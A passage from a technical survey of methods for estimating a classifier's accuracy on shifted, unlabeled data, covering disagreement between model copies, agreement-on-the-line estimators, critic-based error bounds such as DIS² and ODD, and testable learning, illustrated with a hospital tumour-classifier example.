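If calibration is only approximate, the gap between expected error and expected disagreement is at most the absolute difference between the two sides of the calibration condition, summed over q. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, this sum, the calibration error, was 4.4 to 4.9 points for copies trained on different images and 9.8 to 10.1 points for copies trained on the same images. The actual gaps were 1.2 to 1.3 points and 3.0 to 3.3 points, so the bound was three to four times the actual gap, but it was larger where the gap was larger.

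The theorem is about the average over all possible pairs and does not explain why one pair is usually enough. Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement varied little between pairs, with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

### What the calibration condition costs

The theorem holds for any target distribution on which the copies are calibrated. Kirsch and Gal objected that this condition makes the argument circular, because checking calibration requires target labels, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after seeing a draft of the objection.

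Calibration was also worse on shifted data and on inputs where models disagreed more, which are the cases where it matters most. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 copies of a network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs from the same ten classes. Calibration error rose as they included inputs with more disagreement, and it was higher on CINIC-10. They found the same pattern with ImageNet and with PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object.

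By the theorem, then, disagreement, like average confidence, is correct only if the model is calibrated on the target data. Disagreement may still be the better choice, because ensembles are usually better calibrated than single networks. But it misses mistakes that all the copies share. If a new stain at hospital B causes every copy to make the same mistake on 10% of the images, and error and disagreement are both 20% on the rest, then disagreement is 18% overall and the true error is 28%.

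The evidence that disagreement tracks error is stronger than the explanation for why it does. In Kirsch and Gal's own experiments, the gap between error and disagreement leveled off even as calibration got worse, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement, apart from a constant offset. Jiang and colleagues had found that disagreement roughly equaled error for most shifts between the four styles in PACS when the networks were pretrained on ImageNet. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs. We can reasonably expect disagreement to rise when a shift causes more errors, but treating it as the error rate itself requires evidence from similar shifts with known labels. Agreement-on-the-line instead uses many models to estimate the linear relationship from the data.

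### Training models to disagree where the tested model is wrong

If copies of a model share too many of its mistakes, one remedy is to train other models that don't. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, a different group from the developers of Mandoline, do this in several rounds:

1. Train an ensemble of check models on the labeled source data.
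2. Flag each target input on which the ensemble's majority vote differs from the tested model's prediction.
3. Give each flagged input the majority vote as a provisional label.
4. Train a new ensemble on the source data and the flagged inputs, with a small weight on the provisional labels, and flag the target inputs again.
5. After the last round, estimate accuracy as the share of target inputs without a flag.

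Suppose the first ensemble flags 150 of B's 1,000 images and the final one flags 240. The accuracy estimate falls from 85% to 76%. This is an improvement if the tested model misclassified the 90 additional images and the first ensemble made the same mistakes.

The check models can expose a mistake by predicting the correct label or by disagreeing with each other. Provisional labels help with both. The correct ones make the next ensemble more accurate, and training on flagged inputs makes the models agree more on those inputs, so their remaining disagreement is on inputs not yet flagged.

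The method needs check models that are right where the tested model is right, keep disagreeing with it on flagged inputs, and are either right or diverse on its remaining mistakes. Chen and colleagues proved a bound on the estimate's error when these conditions hold. In a test with handwritten digits as source data and digits on colored backgrounds as target data, the check models were wrong on at most 3.4% of the inputs that the tested model got right, and they agreed with it on at most 0.7% of flagged inputs. Even with these values, the bound allows an error of about a third of the true accuracy, so the experiments support the method better than the bound does.

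Chen and colleagues built the ensembles in two ways. In the first, they started each model from different random weights. In the second, they trained a network to produce similar internal features on source and target data, and used versions saved during training as the ensemble. The table gives the mean absolute error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, over 59 pairs of source and target datasets. "Single check model" is proxy risk, an earlier method that trains one model to disagree with the tested model as much as possible. Proxy risk was a forerunner of the trained critics used for error bounds.

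| Target data | Average confidence | Single check model | Ensemble, random weights | Ensemble, matched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 40.4 | 8.5 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| Office objects | 5.4 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 35.3 | 5.3 | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| Camera-trap photographs | 38.8 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 29.0 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

The ensembles with matched features did well on all five groups, though the comparison left out difference of confidences and average thresholded confidence, which were new or not yet published. Random weights alone did not create enough useful disagreement on digits or corrupted images. They did best on the camera-trap photographs, where class frequencies differ between the source and target data, so matching features can align the wrong classes. Chen and colleagues conclude that users need some prior knowledge of the data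 to choose the best ensemble.

The method also has to train new ensembles for each target dataset, here five rounds of usually five models. It still depends on the check models catching mistakes that the tested model makes. If color is the easiest feature to learn from hospital A's images but misleading at hospital B, every check model may rely on it too, and the provisional labels will not correct a mistake that no ensemble flags.

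## Agreement-on-the-line and what many models reveal together

Agreement between two models reliably estimates their accuracy only if models of that kind are calibrated as a group. Agreement-on-the-line does not need this condition because it uses agreement only to learn how accuracy changes between source and target data. It builds on a pattern in the accuracies of large collections of models.

### Accuracy-on-the-line

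Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line* and plotted each one's target accuracy against its source accuracy. For many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line, so source accuracy was enough to predict target accuracy.

The fit is best on the probit scale, which converts percentages with the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. This turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. The line is then

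Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

where a is the slope and b the intercept. For models trained on CIFAR-10, R² was 0.997 on a newly collected test set and 0.990 on images with artificial fog. It was 0.996 on ImageNetV2 and 0.984 on satellite images from later years. Older methods such as nearest-neighbor classifiers lay on the same line as neural networks. Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more source data moved it along the line but not off it.

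Training on other data sometimes moved models off the line. For photographs from camera traps, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on the camera-trap photographs. Some shifts produced no line. On the lymph-node data, for example, models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies from about 50% to 95%.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) again found a correlation between source and target accuracy, this time under image disturbances that vary continuously in strength. Larger models did better on the target data, but their higher source accuracy explained the advantage.

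Drawing the accuracy line requires target labels, so the pattern alone does not give a label-free estimator.

### Agreement follows the same line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, made the same kind of plot with agreement in place of accuracy. Each point represents a pair of neural networks and shows how often they agree on source inputs and on target inputs. Across more than 20 benchmarks and hundreds of networks, the researchers found three properties:

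1. When accuracy has a strong linear pattern (R² of at least 0.95), so does agreement.
2. The two lines then have almost the same slope and intercept.
3. When accuracy has a weak linear pattern (R² of at most 0.75), so does agreement.

The table shows both lines for five target datasets.

| Target data | Accuracy: slope | Accuracy: intercept | Accuracy: R² | Agreement: slope | Agreement: intercept | Agreement: R² |
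|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.834 | −0.228 | 0.995 | 0.870 | −0.239 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.972 | −0.274 | 0.993 |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 0.952 | −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954 | −0.121 | 0.995 |
| Camelyon17 (lymph-node tissue) | 0.373 | 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381 | 0.075 | 0.226 |
| iWildCam (camera traps) | 0.700 | −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411 | −0.094 | 0.424 |

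Suppose a network has 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is 1.645 on the probit scale. For foggy images, the agreement line gives 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.192, or 88.3%. The accuracy line gives 0.834 × 1.645 − 0.228 = 1.144, or 87.4%. The agreement line's estimate, which uses no target labels, is only 0.9 points higher.

The agreement line is slightly steeper than the accuracy line on all six datasets that Baek and colleagues highlight as having strong lines, and it gives the higher estimate at 95% source accuracy. The difference in slope was statistically significant only for CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set. For a network with 95% source accuracy, the agreement line gives an estimated accuracy of 87.6% on that test set, and the accuracy line gives 83.6%.

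Agreement can differ from accuracy even when their lines match. For example, two networks with source accuracies of 95% and 80% can agree on at most 85% of source inputs, which is less than their average accuracy of 87.5%. The lines match because agreement and accuracy change in the same way between source and target data, and this does not require the networks to be calibrated.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) also found that agreement can be useful without calibration. Calibration was much worse on RxRx1 (cell images) than on ImageNet-R (artistic renditions of ImageNet classes), yet the rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was higher on RxRx1 (0.979 versus 0.926).

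### ALine-S and ALine-D

Baek and colleagues turned the pattern into two estimators. The simpler one, ALine-S, works as follows:

1. Collect several networks trained on the source data, including the one under test.
2. Measure how often each pair agrees on source inputs and on target inputs.
3. Convert these percentages to the probit scale and fit a line through them by least squares.
4. Measure the tested network's accuracy on labeled source data and use the line to convert it into a target accuracy.

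ALine-S gives the same estimate to any two networks with the same source accuracy, even if one of them does much worse on the target data. ALine-D allows each network to lie above or below the common line. On the probit scale, let s_i and t_i be network i's source and target accuracy, and let S_ij and T_ij be the source and target agreement of networks i and j. ALine-D keeps the fitted slope a and assumes that

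T_ij − a·S_ij = ½(t_i − a·s_i) + ½(t_j − a·s_j)

The left side is the intercept of the line with slope a through the pair's agreement point. The right side is the average of the corresponding intercepts for the two networks' accuracies, and the only unknowns are t_i and t_j.

ALine-D needs at least three networks, because two give only one equation for two unknown target accuracies, while three give three equations for three unknowns. With n networks there are n(n − 1)/2 equations, one per pair, and ALine-D uses least squares to find the target accuracies that fit them best.

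Suppose three networks each have 95% source accuracy and the fitted slope is 0.87. The intercept is −0.24 for the pair of networks 1 and 2, and −0.34 for each pair that includes network 3. Network 3's intercept is then −0.34 − 0.34 + 0.24 = −0.44, and networks 1 and 2 each have an intercept of −0.24. ALine-D estimates target accuracies of 88.3% for networks 1 and 2 and 83.9% for network 3. Network 3's estimate is lower because its agreement with the others fell further on the target data. ALine-S uses the average pair intercept of −0.307 and estimates 87.0% for all three.

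In Baek and colleagues' tests, ALine-D's errors were never larger than ALine-S's and were usually smaller than those of confidence-based estimators.

Training many networks takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried using versions of one network saved during a single training run. They saved a ResNet18 after every five passes through the CIFAR-10 training data and a ResNet50 after every pass through ImageNet. Even these closely related versions produced agreement lines that matched the accuracy lines. ALine-D's mean absolute error across the run was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1, another new test set, and 3.61 points on ImageNetV2, compared with 1.11 and 2.06 points for independently trained networks.

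Hospital B could use this shortcut if hospital A had kept the saved versions of its classifier. Otherwise, B would have to train its own networks on A's images. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) points out the drawback of needing many models. In its experiments, ALine-D used a pool of 48, while most competing methods needed only one.

### Why the points form a line

Miller and colleagues showed how an accuracy line can arise in a simple setting. Suppose two equally common classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1, and the inputs in each class are normally distributed with mean yμ and covariance Σ. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x. For the positive class, θ·x is normally distributed with mean θ·μ and standard deviation √(θᵀΣθ), so

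accuracy = Φ( θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ) )

If the shift multiplies the class means by α and the standard deviations by γ, the expression in parentheses is multiplied by α/γ, whatever the weights θ. On the probit scale, all linear classifiers therefore lie on the same line through the origin, with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% source accuracy has 87.5% target accuracy.

Miller and colleagues also allowed the class means to move in a random direction. With many input dimensions, this direction is almost perpendicular to the weights of any classifier trained independently of it, so the line barely changes. The classifiers can stop falling on a line if someone chooses the direction after seeing them.

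The linear relationship can also break if the shift changes the shape of the covariance, for example by adding equal noise to every pixel when natural images vary more in some directions than in others. When Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with equal, independent noise on every pixel, the accuracy line had an R² of 0.44. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93. Baek and colleagues found that this change also strengthened the agreement line. The theory is incomplete, though, because it covers only accuracy and predicts an intercept of zero, while measured intercepts are as low as −0.309.

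Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, studied disagreement directly in random features models. These are two-layer networks in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights W and training fits only the output weights c:

f(x) = c · σ(Wx/√d) / √N

Here d is the number of input dimensions, N is the number of hidden units (the network's width), and σ is a nonlinear function. The output is a number, so Lee and colleagues defined disagreement as the average squared difference between two models' outputs. They let the training set size, d and N grow in proportion and asked whether models of different widths lie on one line when the covariance of the inputs changes.

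| Setting | Is disagreement on a line? |
|---|---|
| More hidden units than training examples, no regularization | Yes, exactly |
| More hidden units than training examples, with ridge regularization | Approximately |
| Fewer hidden units than training examples | No |
| Both models have the same first-layer weights | No |

Without ridge regularization (a penalty on large output weights), and with enough hidden units, only one term in the formula for disagreement depends on the width, so changing the width changes source and target disagreement in a fixed proportion. If two models share their first-layer weights, two terms depend on the width in different ways, and the proportion is no longer fixed.

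When the exact line for disagreement exists, it has the same slope as the line for prediction error, but the intercepts can differ. An estimator that takes both the slope and intercept from disagreement, as ALine-S does from agreement, would then be off by a constant amount. The result is about squared error in a simplified network, so it does not show how often the intercepts differ for real classifiers.

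There is still no general explanation for why the agreement and accuracy lines match. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that the earlier work does not even establish when independently trained models agree, and looks for conditions under which they do.

### The built-in check

Anyone with unlabeled target data can check whether agreement follows a line. If it does not, Baek and colleagues' third property suggests that accuracy does not either, and users should not trust the estimate. They present this check as an advantage over the other estimators, which give no comparable warning. It would have correctly flagged the lymph-node data, where the linear fit was poor for both agreement (R² = 0.226) and accuracy (R² = 0.263).

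The check relies on a pattern that has been observed but that nobody has proved. Agreement does not depend on the labels, so it cannot reveal a change in how labels relate to inputs, such as the pathologists labeling borderline growths differently.

Lee and colleagues found cases where checking for an agreement line would have been falsely reassuring. They trained random features models on CIFAR-10, a smaller version of ImageNet and the lymph-node images, then tested them on shifted data. Disagreement followed a line on all three datasets, but prediction error did not follow a clear one, especially on the last two. They attribute this to changes in the relationship between inputs and labels. A missing agreement line is therefore a good reason to reject an estimate, but finding one is weaker evidence that the estimate is right.

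The method can also give wrong estimates when models rely on the same spurious feature. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which one group of images was much more common than another. In one dataset, most cats were indoors and most dogs were outdoors. The target data contained both groups equally. When the background or another spurious feature was correlated with the label, accuracy followed a curve even on the probit scale, and agreement followed a different curve above it. The models probably agreed too often because they had learned the same misleading feature and made the same mistakes. Estimates based on agreement would therefore have been too high. Without spurious features, agreement and accuracy matched almost perfectly. On some other shifts, the accuracy line slopes downward.

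Similar problems can arise with tabular data. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) tests models on tables converted into text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text). It reports that training on uncurated embeddings can cause models to collapse and can make predictions from the line spurious. It also recommends plotting the F1 score, since accuracy can be insensitive to shifts that involve unbalanced classes.

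### Which models have matching lines

Baek and colleagues observed that the agreement line matched the accuracy line only for neural networks. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, random forests, nearest-neighbor classifiers, kernel methods and linear models lay on the same accuracy line as the networks. Several of these families also had agreement lines, but with slopes and intercepts that differed from those of the accuracy line. Estimating the accuracy line from agreement between random forests could therefore give a wrong answer even when the fit looks good.

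In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena and colleagues (2024) found that linear classifiers do show matching lines when their inputs are features from CLIP, an image model, instead of raw pixels. The quality of the features may therefore matter more than whether the classifier is a neural network.

They mainly asked whether the method works for foundation models after light fine-tuning, a short period of further training on a specific task. Fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model might remain so similar that they make the same mistakes on target data. Agreement would then fall less than accuracy, and the estimates would be too high.

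The researchers compared three ways of making the copies differ: giving the output layer different random starting weights, changing the order of the training examples, and training each copy on a different random 10% of the data. The table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score, so an estimate of 55% for a true accuracy of 50% counts as a 10% error. The CIFAR-10-C results are for linear classifiers on CLIP features, and the others are for fully fine-tuned GPT-2 and OPT language models.

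| Target data | Random output layer | Different data order | Different training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (images) | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| SQuAD-Shifts Amazon (questions about reviews) | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| SQuAD-Shifts Reddit (questions about posts) | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

Only random output layers reliably made the lines match. With the other two methods, agreement was nearly as high on target data as on source data. Jiang and colleagues had found that different training images worked better than different starting weights, but they trained whole networks from scratch and did not rely on how agreement changes from source to target data. When Saxena and colleagues trained networks from scratch for up to 200 passes through the data, all three methods produced matching lines.

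Combining different foundation models also worked for language tasks. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, Llama 2, Alpaca and Vicuna lay on a single accuracy line despite their different pretraining data, and their agreement followed almost the same line. Earlier work had found that different pretrained image models lay on different accuracy lines, so mixing them is riskier.

Users should also require the agreement line to fit closely. Saxena and colleagues excluded target datasets where its R² was 0.95 or lower. For CIFAR-100 images blurred as if seen through frosted glass, R² was 0.93, yet ALine-D's average error was 66% of the true accuracy. The method was also unreliable for different pretraining checkpoints of the language model OLMo-7B used without fine-tuning.

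### Restoring the line by adapting the models

Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* that test-time adaptation, which updates a trained model using unlabeled target inputs, can restore the line. One such method, TENT, adjusts the network's normalization layers to make its predictions on those inputs more confident.

On the lymph-node data, adaptation raised R² from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement and from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, ALine's estimation error fell from 11.99 to 2.34 points after the models were adapted with TENT. The improvement appeared across nine shifts, seven adaptation methods and more than 30 network architectures.

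This is probably because adaptation brings the data closer to the setting that Miller and colleagues analyzed. Kim and colleagues compared each class's average internal features on clean and noisy images. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, rose from 0.69 to 0.99 after TENT. The covariances also became much more similar in shape. The remaining shift was mostly a change of scale, for which the theory predicted a slope of 0.753, close to the measured 0.778.

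The estimate is for the adapted model, so hospital B would have to use that model to benefit from it. Adaptation results depend on settings such as the learning rate, but models adapted with different settings lay on the same line. Kim and colleagues used this to choose settings on CIFAR-10-C without target labels, and the chosen models' accuracy was within 1 point of the best available.

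## Upper bounds on error from worst-case disagreement

Most label-free estimators return a best guess, which can be too high or too low. If the estimate is too low, hospital B labels images it didn't need to label. If it is too high, B relies on a classifier that misses tumors. Suppose B needs at least 75% accuracy and an estimator returns 80%. Even if B knows that the estimator is off by 7 points on average, it can't tell how likely the true accuracy is to be below 75%. B can check its requirement more directly with an upper bound on the error rate. If the error is at most 22%, accuracy is at least 78% and the classifier is good enough, even if the bound is well above a true error of 12%. The disadvantage is that a bound that is too loose leads B to reject good classifiers.

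### The classical divergence bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for whole families of two-class classifiers, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of features. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the family satisfies

target error ≤ source error + D + 4√( (2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ) + λ

D is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the pair disagrees on m source inputs and how often it disagrees on m target inputs. The VC dimension d measures how flexible the family is, and is 11 for linear classifiers with ten features. λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves. If the best one is wrong on 4% of A's images and 6% of B's, λ is 10%.

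The proof compares the tested classifier h with this best joint classifier h*. Wherever h is wrong on target data, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. Apart from sampling error, their disagreement on target data is at most D higher than on source data. On source data, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

In practice, the bound is usually vacuous, meaning it exceeds 100%. With ten features, 5,000 images from each hospital and a 1% failure rate, the sampling term alone is 82 percentage points. With 512 features, it is 550 points.

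D can also be very large. Suppose one classifier labels every image as a tumor and another labels only images with hospital A's stain as tumors. They agree on all of A's images and disagree on all of B's, so D is 100 points, even if hospital B would never use either classifier. Finally, λ cannot be measured without target labels.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 bounds of this general kind. None of the original papers had calculated the full value of its bound, and 22 of the bounds contained a term that requires target labels or an untestable assumption. Breitholtz and Johansson then tested four bounds on digits and chest X-rays, using covariate shift with overlapping support, and all four bounds on error were above 100%.

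Some bounds fell below 100% after the researchers used part of the source data to choose a starting point for the analysis, which reduced the penalty for the network's flexibility. The tightest bound that needed no target labels used importance weighting, but the researchers assumed that the importance weights were known exactly. The guarantee is also for the average error of networks with randomly perturbed parameters, so it does not cover one particular network.

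### Replacing the unknown labels with a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, bound the error of one given classifier instead of a whole family. Their method, DIS², uses the disagreement discrepancy between the tested classifier h and another labeling rule g:

Δ(h, g) = disagreement on target data − disagreement on source data

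The true labels y* are also a labeling rule, and a classifier's disagreement with them is its error. Therefore

target error = source error + Δ(h, y*)

This is a rearrangement, and the last term is unknown. DIS² replaces it with the discrepancy of a critic, a second model trained to agree with h on source data and disagree with it on target data. The method assumes that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. The critic's labels don't have to resemble the true ones, because only the size of the discrepancy matters.

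With n_S source examples and n_T target examples that played no part in training the critic, the bound is

target error ≤ source error + Δ(h, critic) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) )

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the assumption is true. Suppose the tumor classifier has a 10% source error, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source images and 28% of target images. The discrepancy is 25 points. With 5,000 examples from each hospital and δ = 0.01, the sampling term is 4.8 points. The target error is therefore at most 10 + 25 + 4.8 = 39.8%.

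The sampling term does not depend on the size of the network, because the critic is already fixed when its discrepancy is measured. The factor of 4 appears because each source example affects both the source error and the source disagreement, so it can move the total by twice as much as a target example. The sampling term is still large when the target sample is small. With 68 target images, the size of the smallest test set in the experiments, and 5,000 source images, it would be 18.9 points.

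The critic is a linear classifier that takes either the tested network's internal features or its raw class scores (logits) as input. To train it, Rosenfeld and Garg minimize the sum of two losses. On source inputs, they use the standard cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the critic's probability for the class that h predicts. On target inputs, they use

log( 1 + exp(critic's score for h's class − its average score for the other classes) )

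This loss falls as the critic moves away from h's prediction. The method trains several critics and keeps the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.

### Coverage on 11 vision datasets

Rosenfeld and Garg tested DIS² on 11 vision datasets, including BREEDS, the lymph-node images and satellite photographs. They reported separate results for networks with domain-adversarial training, which makes it hard to tell from a network's internal features whether an input is from the source or the target data.

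| Method | MAE, other training | Coverage, other training | MAE, domain-adversarial | Coverage, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12.2% | 10.8 | 1.7% |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 16.7% | 10.9 | 1.7% |
| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | 6.7 | 30.0% | 8.4 | 18.3% |
| Confidence optimal transport (COT) | 6.9 | 25.6% | 8.1 | 18.3% |
| DIS², features | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
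| DIS², logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 9.4 | 75.0% |
| DIS², logits, no sampling term | 8.3 | 75.6% | 6.4 | 41.7% |

An estimator that is too high as often as it is too low has about 50% coverage. The confidence-based methods had much lower coverage, so they usually overestimated accuracy. Rosenfeld and Garg found that these overestimates grew as the true accuracy fell. With logits, the DIS² bound was almost always valid, but its estimates were, on average, more than twice as far off as those of ATC or COT. If a classifier's true error is 20% and the bound is 35%, a hospital that can accept at most 25% error will reject the classifier even though it meets the limit.

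To make the comparison fairer, Rosenfeld and Garg also lowered each estimator's accuracy predictions by a margin chosen on the other datasets. With a coverage goal of 95%, ATC and COT both reached 94.4% coverage, with MAEs of 15.0 and 14.0 points respectively. A simple safety margin therefore achieves much of what DIS² does, but when the adjusted estimators overestimated accuracy, they did so by an average of 8.8 points (ATC) and 6.5 points (COT), compared with 0.1 for DIS².

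Domain-adversarial training reduced DIS²'s coverage because it limits how large a critic's discrepancy can be. In the worked example, suppose we guess that an image is from hospital B whenever the critic and the classifier disagree, and from A otherwise. This is right for 97% of A's images and 28% of B's, or 62.5% on average. In general, if the critic has discrepancy Δ, this rule has accuracy (1 + Δ)/2. If training ensures that no such rule can be right more than 52% of the time, no critic can have a discrepancy above 4 points. But the true error can still rise by more than that, for example if training gives B's tumors the same features as A's healthy tissue. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure from the assumption. Even here, DIS² overestimated accuracy by only 5.3 points on average when it failed, compared with 10.0 for ATC.

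### Which labelings count as plausible

Rosenfeld and Garg illustrate the assumption with a drawing of circles and squares. The source shapes are labeled, and the target shapes lie in a separate region with their labels hidden. A straight line separates the two regions perfectly, so the classical divergence is at its maximum. This makes the classical bound vacuous for every classifier.

The DIS² bound depends on the classifier. In one version of the drawing, the classifier's boundary runs midway between the source circles and squares. For the classifier to be wrong on every target shape, the boundary between the true labels would have to bend sharply between the regions. A straight-line critic that fits the source labels can disagree with the classifier on only about half the target shapes, so the error bound is about 50%. In another version, the classifier's boundary has a different angle,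 and a straight-line critic can fit the source labels and disagree with the classifier on every target shape, so the bound is 100%.

In the first version, the sharply bent labeling is possible, but Rosenfeld and Garg consider it unlikely. They cite experiments in which a linear classifier on a network's existing features could do well on shifted data, and they note that the true labels are not chosen to defeat the tested classifier. This argument is reasonable for ordinary shifts, but it is not a proof, and target inputs alone cannot confirm it. If B's pathologists count borderline growths as tumors, the critic and the bound stay the same, and the bound remains valid only if the extra errors fit within the critic's discrepancy.

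The user decides which labelings count as plausible by choosing the critic's inputs. A critic given all the features can represent more labelings than one given only the logits, which is why it gave perfect coverage but much looser bounds. As Rosenfeld and Garg kept fewer combinations of features, the bounds became tighter and eventually failed. They could partly anticipate this failure from how the critic trained. With enough features, it quickly learned to agree with the classifier on source data, but with too few, it learned slowly and unevenly. They turned this pattern into a score that roughly tracked how tight each bound was.

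One could object, as Rosenfeld and Garg themselves do, that the assumption is equivalent to the conclusion, apart from sampling error. But people can judge in advance whether the assumption holds, as the case of domain-adversarial training shows, whereas it is hard to tell when a confidence threshold will transfer.

The equivalence also provides a way to test the assumption later with target labels. Among shifts with at least 500 target examples and no domain-adversarial training, the researchers confirmed it for 55.7% of cases with features and 25.7% with logits, allowing a one-in-a-million chance of error in each case. The other cases were inconclusive.

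### Overlapping data and better critics

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, address a conflict in the critic's training. If a type of image is common at both hospitals, the source loss rewards the critic for agreeing with the classifier on it, while the target loss rewards it for disagreeing. They found that this conflict makes training unstable and can produce critics that disagree more than necessary.

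The ODD method trains another classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. It then multiplies each target input's disagreement loss by the estimated probability that the input came from the target data. An image that is equally likely to have come from either hospital gets half the weight of one that could only have come from hospital B.

In Mishra and Liu's rerun of the experiments without domain-adversarial training, ODD with logits reduced the MAE from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but coverage fell from 98.9% to 93.4%. When ODD's bound failed and DIS²'s held, ODD overestimated accuracy by 2.5 points on average. Mishra and Liu suspect that ODD sometimes overestimates how much the datasets overlap.

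ODD also assumes that the classifier's errors in the overlapping region make up no larger a share of the target data than of the source data. Ordinary covariate shift can violate this assumption. In the earlier scanner example, both hospitals used both scanners, so all the images overlapped, but the classifier's error still rose from 10% to 17.5% because hospital B used the old scanner more often. ODD's gradual weights reduce this problem, since old-scanner images are more typical of B and keep more of their weight.

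Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found the opposite problem, that the bound can be too low. With more than two classes, minimizing DIS²'s training loss can miss the critic with the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data and a critic that can represent any function.

Suppose there are ten classes, and one kind of image makes up 7% of the source data and 10% of the target data. The worst-case critic disagrees with h on all these images, because doing so adds 3 points to the discrepancy. Suppose the critic being trained gives all ten classes the same score on these images. Raising the score of h's class relative to the others reduces the source loss at a rate of 0.07 × 9/10 = 0.063 and increases the target loss at a rate of 0.10 × 1/2 = 0.050. The total loss falls, so the trained critic agrees with h on these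 images and misses the 3 points. With ten classes, this happens whenever an input is between 56% and 100% as common in the source data as in the target data, but it doesn't happen with two classes.

Marchant and colleagues propose −log(1 − p) as the target loss, where p is again the critic's probability for h's class. They give a proof that this loss is consistent, meaning that minimizing it also maximizes the true discrepancy in the limit. But the result seems to need an extra condition when there are more than two classes. In the example, the new loss is lowest when p = 0.07/(0.07 + 0.10) = 41%, no matter how the critic divides the other 59%. If another class gets more than 41%, the critic disagrees with h, as it should. If the nine other classes share the 59% equally, each gets less than 7%, so h's class is still the most probable and the critic agrees with h.

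Across 130 combinations of shifts and models, the new loss found the larger discrepancy almost 80% of the time, and its advantage grew when an adversary chose some of the target data. It also improved an existing test that uses critics to detect harmful shifts. But for small values of δ, bounds based on either loss failed more often than their guarantee allows. Rosenfeld and Garg had not seen this in their experiments, where they checked only models without domain-adversarial training.

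ODD's correction uses a less pessimistic critic and gets tighter bounds by assuming more about the overlap. Marchant and colleagues instead use a more pessimistic critic, so that the original assumption is more likely to hold. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid accepting a bad classifier has more reason to use the second approach.

### Certifying low error or declining to answer

Another line of theory allows a method to give no answer. In testable learning with distribution shift, which Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) introduced in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, an algorithm receives labeled source data and unlabeled target data. It either accepts and returns a classifier or rejects the target data. Two conditions must hold with high probability:

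- Soundness: if the algorithm accepts, the classifier's target error is at most ε.
- Completeness: if source and target inputs have the same distribution, the algorithm accepts.

Without completeness, an algorithm could satisfy the definition by always rejecting. Unlike DIS², these algorithms train their own classifier instead of evaluating an existing one. In the simplest setting, they also assume that one rule from a known family, such as a linear boundary, gives the correct label for every source and target input.

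One algorithm looks for target inputs whose labels the source data leave uncertain. Suppose the source data determine the angle of a linear boundary through the origin to within one degree. All the remaining boundaries then give the same label to any input outside a thin wedge. If only 0.5% of target inputs fall inside the wedge, the classifier can be wrong on at most 0.5% of target inputs. If 20% fall inside it, the algorithm rejects the target data.

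Another technique compares moments, which are averages of products of input features, such as the average of x₁x₂. If all moments up to a certain degree match, every polynomial up to that degree has the same average on source and target data, including the squared difference between two polynomials of half the degree. A good fit on the source data therefore implies a good fit on the target data for families of classifiers that low-degree polynomials approximate closely enough from above and below.

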